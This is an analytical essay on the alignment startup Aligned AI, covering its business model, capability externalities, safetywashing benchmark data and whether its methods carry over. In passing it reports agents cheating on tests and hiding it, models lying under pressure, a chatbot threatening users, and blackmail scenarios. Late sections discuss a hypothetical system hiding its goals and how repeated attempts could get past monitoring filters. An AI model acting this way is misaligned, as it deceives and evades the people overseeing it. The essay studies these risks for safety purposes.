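Even where customers value alignment, the model's developer is best placed to sell it. OpenAI made InstructGPT the default in a service its customers already used. Alignment work at a few large laboratories can therefore reach much of "everybody else" without a company like Aligned AI in between.

An outside supplier can use ACE only if it can train the customer's system, because ACE changes what a system learns. A business that only rents a model usually can't offer that access, although it can put a filter around the model or test its answers. Aligned AI's bias tools and filters suit these customers, but they compete with safeguards the model's developer may include at no extra charge.

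The openings are probably at companies that build their own systems for robots or medical images, since they control the training and may have no alignment team. Models with downloadable weights are another possibility, because customers can modify them and the four that Gray Swan tested all cheated fairly often. Gorman had these developers in mind in 2022, though many of them may have less to spend than the large laboratories.

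When the company announced its founding, one reader asked roughly what it would cost to have a language model with 20 billion parameters aligned. Another suspected that selling alignment would take as much persuasion as technical skill, and advised the founders to hire people who knew the market and to sell alignment together with services companies already wanted, such as help with bias and privacy. Businesses prefer to show their algorithms to as few outsiders as possible, so a supplier that offered several services would have an advantage. EquitAI and faAIr fit that advice, whether or not it influenced them.

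Independent testing may be a better business than independent repair, because a developer can fix its own model but can't give an outsider's opinion of it. Gray Swan pays for the tests behind its free public tracker and sells private evaluations to AI developers. It needs its written policy on conflicts of interest because the companies it ranks are also potential customers. Aligned AI's faAIr was a product of this type, but it measured gender bias, which is only a small part of what a buyer would want to know.

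The general case for safety startups doesn't depend on any one company succeeding. Advocates argue that investors will fund risky projects that charities and large laboratories avoid, since one big success can pay for many failures. They also say that customers quickly tell a founder whether a partial solution is useful, and that a team that has finished one project is better prepared for the next. They expect most of the startups to fail, and concede that customers can judge only how safe a product seems, that companies will be tempted to exaggerate, and that methods that suit today's AI may stop working on more capable systems. They therefore want investors who will wait years for technical results instead of asking for quarterly profits. Aligned AI's $730,000 round alone could not have funded the company for that long.

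## Does selling alignment speed up AI or draw effort from the hard problems?

A safety startup that finds paying customers could still do harm if its products make AI a better investment and so bring dangerous systems sooner. Its customers might also draw its researchers toward problems that matter little for those systems. A critic of alignment research in general makes the first argument, and readers of the 2022 post announcing Aligned AI raised the second with the founders.

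### Acceleration

When safety work makes AI more powerful or speeds up its development as a side effect, researchers call this a capability externality. The critic thought a worrying amount of alignment research has this effect, on an argument with four premises:

1. Much alignment research fixes the faults of today's models, which makes them perform better.
2. Better models make AI companies more attractive to investors.
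3. The extra money brings powerful AI sooner.
4. Researchers have given little reason to expect the same fixes to work on much more powerful systems.

If all four are true, the research brings dangerous AI closer without preparing anyone for it. The critic argued that if GPT-3 had been wildly misaligned, it would have been too weak to threaten humanity, but investors would have found AI companies much less attractive.

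Gorman can hardly dispute the first premise, since her sales pitch relies on it. The link to investment is less certain. One reader pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney and insulted and threatened some users soon after its launch in February 2023. The reader said it was about as misaligned as a language model could be, and people thought it was cute. The critic replied that Microsoft would have struggled to gain market share if it had been unable to control the chatbot. The critic had used "aligned" to mean only that a model behaves in a way that suits its parent company's profits.

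The Bing episode shows that people will forgive a strange chatbot for a while, but few businesses would have built on one that stayed strange. Yet companies now sell agents that cheat in more than half of test runs. Investors seem to need models that do roughly what customers ask, which is much less than full alignment.

The critic's case is stronger for robots. No sensible developer would sell a house-cleaning robot with a hand-written goal such as minimising dust, because the robot would go wrong during training. The product has to wait until someone can teach the robot what its owner wants, so a company that fixes the misalignment ends the delay. This is also Gorman's selling point. If a tool brought to market many of the commercial models that she says never get there, building models would be more profitable.

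The third premise is plausible because money buys computing power. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) found a 96.5% rank correlation between the computing power used to train base language models and the models' general capability.

But even if the first three premises are true, the research could be worth doing. It gains time for safety if it brings forward the methods that would make dangerous AI safe by more than it brings forward dangerous AI itself. The critic assumes that it will barely bring those methods forward, because fixes for today's AI won't work on future AI. Gorman thinks they will. The acceleration objection therefore depends largely on whether she is right about this.

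The answer also depends on how far alignment is itself a capability. A filter that blocks toxic text can make a chatbot easier to sell but not more capable, so it speeds up AI only through the money it brings in. A method that let AI learn from two or three examples instead of hundreds, as Gorman says children do, would speed up AI directly, and developers could use it for any goal. Armstrong believes nobody can build an ability to extend only values. If he is right, his method would also improve a system's understanding of everything else, which strengthens the objection that selling alignment speeds up AI. The objection is weaker against Gorman's more modest claim that alignment makes a product better at the job its user wants.

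### How much could one small company add?

Anthropic is developing its AI systems twice as fast as last year, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026), although its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for a slower pace. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a critic's list of the company's recent activities, including $500 billion in deals for computing power and the use of Claude to lead 26% of its AI development tasks. Amodei called these activities ordinary business.

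Aligned AI is tiny by comparison. The $500 billion is about 685,000 times its $730,000 funding round. Even in May 2023, the newsletter in which Kahn described Aligned AI's content filter also reported that Anthropic had just raised $450 million.

Money is an imperfect measure, though, because a large laboratory can adopt a small team's idea. Developers take this possibility seriously. Anthropic removed from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that the confidential details could help its competitors move faster.

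Aligned AI kept ACE secret for its first years, which would have limited any acceleration, but secrecy also limits the benefit. In the March 2022 question session, Armstrong said the company's goal was to distribute alignment solutions to those developing powerful, transformative AI. If a large laboratory adopted ACE, both *a* and *b* would grow, so the company's small size is a good defence only until it achieves that goal.

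Aligned AI's business model is a better defence. Amodei told a critic that a responsible company has much more influence over the industry if it is at the frontier, so Anthropic's strategy requires it to build some of the world's most capable models. A company that sells alignment tools to other developers doesn't have to build such models.

### Drift towards what sells

The worry is that customers pay to fix failures they can see, and a small team that works on those has less time for others. If the most dangerous failures appear only in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly any intellectual work a person can, no customer will ask for them to be fixed yet.

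One reader of the founding post told Armstrong they were "slightly worried" that the team would get distracted by immediate deployment issues and make less progress on problems specific to AGI, but were inclined to trust the founders' judgment. The reader also guessed that the company might train several models on the same data, treat disagreement between them as a sign that a situation was new, and then ask a person for help.

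Another, less friendly reader would have supported a plain announcement that Armstrong had good ideas and wanted to build a business on them. But this reader objected that the post implied Armstrong now knew how to align AI, using an approach people had argued about for years, without explaining what had changed. The reply was that the problem was central to alignment, so any progress would count, and that the team had already generated some key concepts. This explained the founders' optimism but not what was new. The version of ACE published in 2025 gives a fuller answer, which partly resembles the first reader's guess.

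The reader who advised the founders to sell alignment together with help on bias and privacy also saw a public benefit. Consultancies that already sold bias and privacy services might start offering alignment too, to avoid losing business to a firm that sold all three. Someone else suggested a partnership with one of these consultancies so that Aligned AI could concentrate on alignment. The founders welcomed the suggestions.

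A partnership protects the research, while a firm that provides all the services itself has to spend time on whatever mainstream customers want. Judging by its products, Aligned AI looks more like the second. Four of its six known tools measure or restrict what a model says, and the latest deals with emotional attachment to chatbots. This work is far removed from preventing human extinction, although the EA Forum entry on the company, last edited in May 2025, still describes it as focused on existential risk.

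But a list of products doesn't show how the staff spent their time. A bias ranking may take a few weeks and a new learning method several years. The company also kept working on ACE until at least 2025, and Armstrong was still writing about the generalisation of values in 2026. The products are consistent with a drift away from the hard problems, but they could also be how a small company paid for its research.

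### When ordinary progress looks like safety

Customers, investors and researchers need a way to tell whether a company is making AI safer. If safety scores rise whenever models become more capable, a developer can train a larger model and present the result as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

They tested for it in three steps:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general capability, such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, in a matrix *B* with one row per model. They rescaled each test to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.
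2. They found the direction PC₁ along which the models differed most, which accounted for 70.8% of the variance. Model *i*'s capability score is (*B* · PC₁)ᵢ.
3. They compared the ranking of the models by capability with their ranking on each safety test. A correlation of 100% means the same order, and −100% the reverse order.

The capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so a safety test that correlates with them about as strongly measures much the same thing. Ren and colleagues treated any correlation below 40% as low.

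| Safety test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers people prefer | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Wins users' votes | 62.1% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resists attempts to get round its safeguards | −31.4% |
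| MACHIAVELLI | Behaves ethically in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |

Ren and colleagues found that about half of the safety tests they examined largely tracked capability. Tests of alignment with human preferences were among them, but this could easily be because capability raises alignment scores, not because alignment improves capability. People prefer competent answers, so a more capable model will score as better aligned even if nobody has worked on its goals. Ren and colleagues list a related argument, that "alignment" in practice has come to mean business alignment, or satisfying preferences about tasks such as summarising and completing code. They distrust verbal arguments on both sides of the debate, but their figures for MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena fit this one well.

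All three bias tests and all the jailbreak tests had low or negative correlations with capability, so larger models would not have automatically solved the problems that Aligned AI's bias tools and prompt filter address. That complicates any simple claim that the company drifted towards distractions. The danger of safetywashing may be greater with generalisation, which is closer to the centre of Gorman's argument. On ImageNet-A, a set of ordinary photographs that image classifiers often misclassify, performance had a 97.9% correlation with accuracy on standard images, so much of what a customer would buy as better generalisation may arrive with the next model anyway. Goal misgeneralisation is different, since a more skilful agent can pursue the wrong goal more effectively, but Ren and colleagues did not test for it.

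The models in that study are now old. Later work has focused on how models behave, and finds a weaker connection with capability. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) separated honesty from accuracy by putting models under pressure to lie. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest. *PropensityBench* (2025) found little connection between general capability and a tendency to choose harmful actions. Gemini 2.5 Pro had one of the worst scores, while Claude 4 Sonnet, another highly rated model, did much better than most.

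Some studies suggest that more capable models behave worse. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reviewed 40 tests and noted preliminary evidence from several that more capable models are easier to attack or misbehave more on their own. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared models released in 2024 and 2025. Models' knowledge had a correlation of 0.60 with success at ordinary tasks but −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. The negative correlation weakened to −0.16 in a larger group of 40 models, so it may not hold generally.

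These findings support Gorman's commercial case. If improving capability doesn't also produce good behaviour, someone has to work on behaviour separately, and customers have a reason to pay for that work. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) reports that safety-specific training reduced agents' vulnerability far more than one would expect from general improvements in capability.

Buyers still have to choose the right test. Wang and colleagues found that three safety tests ranked the same 18 models in different orders. One of the tests asks a model to label records of agents' behaviour as safe or unsafe, and 52.7% of the records are unsafe. Its main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records the model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. A program that always answers "unsafe" scores 2 × 0.527 / (1 + 0.527) = 0.690, higher than five of the 21 real models.

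Aligned AI's content filter raises the same problem. The 97% score Kahn reported came from a challenge created by Google's Jigsaw division, on which OpenAI's system scored 32%. On OpenAI's own test data, Aligned AI's filter scored 93% and OpenAI's scored 79%. But a filter that blocked every response would catch 100% of the problematic ones, and Kahn didn't say how many harmless responses Aligned AI's filter blocked. A customer would need to know that before buying.

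### Do the methods carry over?

In his founding post, Armstrong answered the worry about distraction by arguing that alignment has to be in use throughout "the algorithmic world" before anyone develops AGI. He said the company would begin by offering it as a service for more limited systems, and wrote that his method "scales down as well as up". If this is right, selling to ordinary businesses spreads the tools and tests them while mistakes still do little harm. It also serves the developers outside the largest laboratories, whom Gorman wanted to reach.

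The plan requires the company to reach many developers in time, and its methods for limited AI must also work on general AI. Aligned AI has made little visible progress in reaching developers. On whether the methods will carry over, Gorman told Kahn in May 2023 that methods for making chatbots less toxic should also help stop future systems from harming people in other ways. Many AI ethicists think alignment work distracts from present harms, while the reader of the founding post feared that present problems would distract from alignment. If Gorman is right, the same research can address both concerns.

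Kahn explained the idea in terms of the concepts a system has. A system that understands racism can learn more easily not to produce racist text, and one that understands the value of human life should be less likely to kill everyone. This is plausible where the danger comes from misunderstanding. But in the table above, more capable models were better at recognising moral considerations and behaved worse in the adventure games, which is a reason for caution. Better concepts also won't correct a model that lies under pressure in the MASK test, because it already has the right answer and gives a different one.

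The hardest case for Gorman is a system that seems aligned throughout its training and reveals other goals only once it is powerful enough to succeed. Ordinary customers would be happy with such a system, so their satisfaction is no evidence that it is aligned. One reply is that a system's goals and abilities develop together. Developers will train many systems of intermediate ability over several years, and some of those will attempt deception and fail. People would then notice the problem before any system could do enormous damage.

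Researchers have partly confirmed this reply by catching current models cheating and failing to admit it. But the argument assumes gradual progress, and people may notice a problem without being able to fix it. Evidence from weak systems may also mislead us about powerful ones. A reader of the founding post made this point using people, who usually extend their values sensibly when they live among equals and gain from cooperation. We know much less about how people would behave without those constraints, which a very powerful AI might not face.

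The founding-post discussion also produced a list of what would justify confidence in the company's approach, including good behaviour in every situation that people can fully test, failed attempts to break the method, inspection of the system's internal workings, and strong theoretical arguments about extreme situations. Paying customers can supply a lot of the evidence about behaviour in testable situations and some of the failed attempts to break the method. They can't supply the theory, which another reader thought might be as hard as understanding generalisation.

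Filters may carry over better than concepts, because they don't depend on the system's motives. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists monitoring and blocking classifiers among the safeguards against its own models, and these resemble the filters companies use on chatbots. But it is easier to filter a chatbot that produces toxic text by accident than a system that is trying to get past the filter. If each attempt had an independent 3% chance of success, a system free to make 100 attempts would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰). So operators would have to investigate or shut down the system after the first attempt they caught. A clever system might also find a method with much better odds.

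Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, offer some evidence on how much today's methods achieve. Writing for METR, they agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in Anthropic's models was probably low as of July 2026. Their main reason was the models' limited capabilities. They gave less credit to safeguards and alignment training, and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Limited capability could also look like safety in one of Wang and colleagues' tests, which counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the least knowledgeable models, scored best.

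The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. It also concerned Anthropic's methods, so it doesn't show that ACE would fail. But Anthropic has far more money than Aligned AI and strong commercial reasons to make its models behave well. If alignment methods developed for today's products gave good protection against more dangerous failures, Anthropic is one of the first places where reviewers should have found that protection. Anthropic acknowledges that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow, and that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

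AI's limited capability is unlikely to protect people for long. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, concluded that the abilities AI needs for AI research are both improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged the catastrophic risk from the July models to be low, but thought they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Alignment work that also makes AI more capable reduces the protection that remains, so it has to make systems safer by at least as much in other ways.
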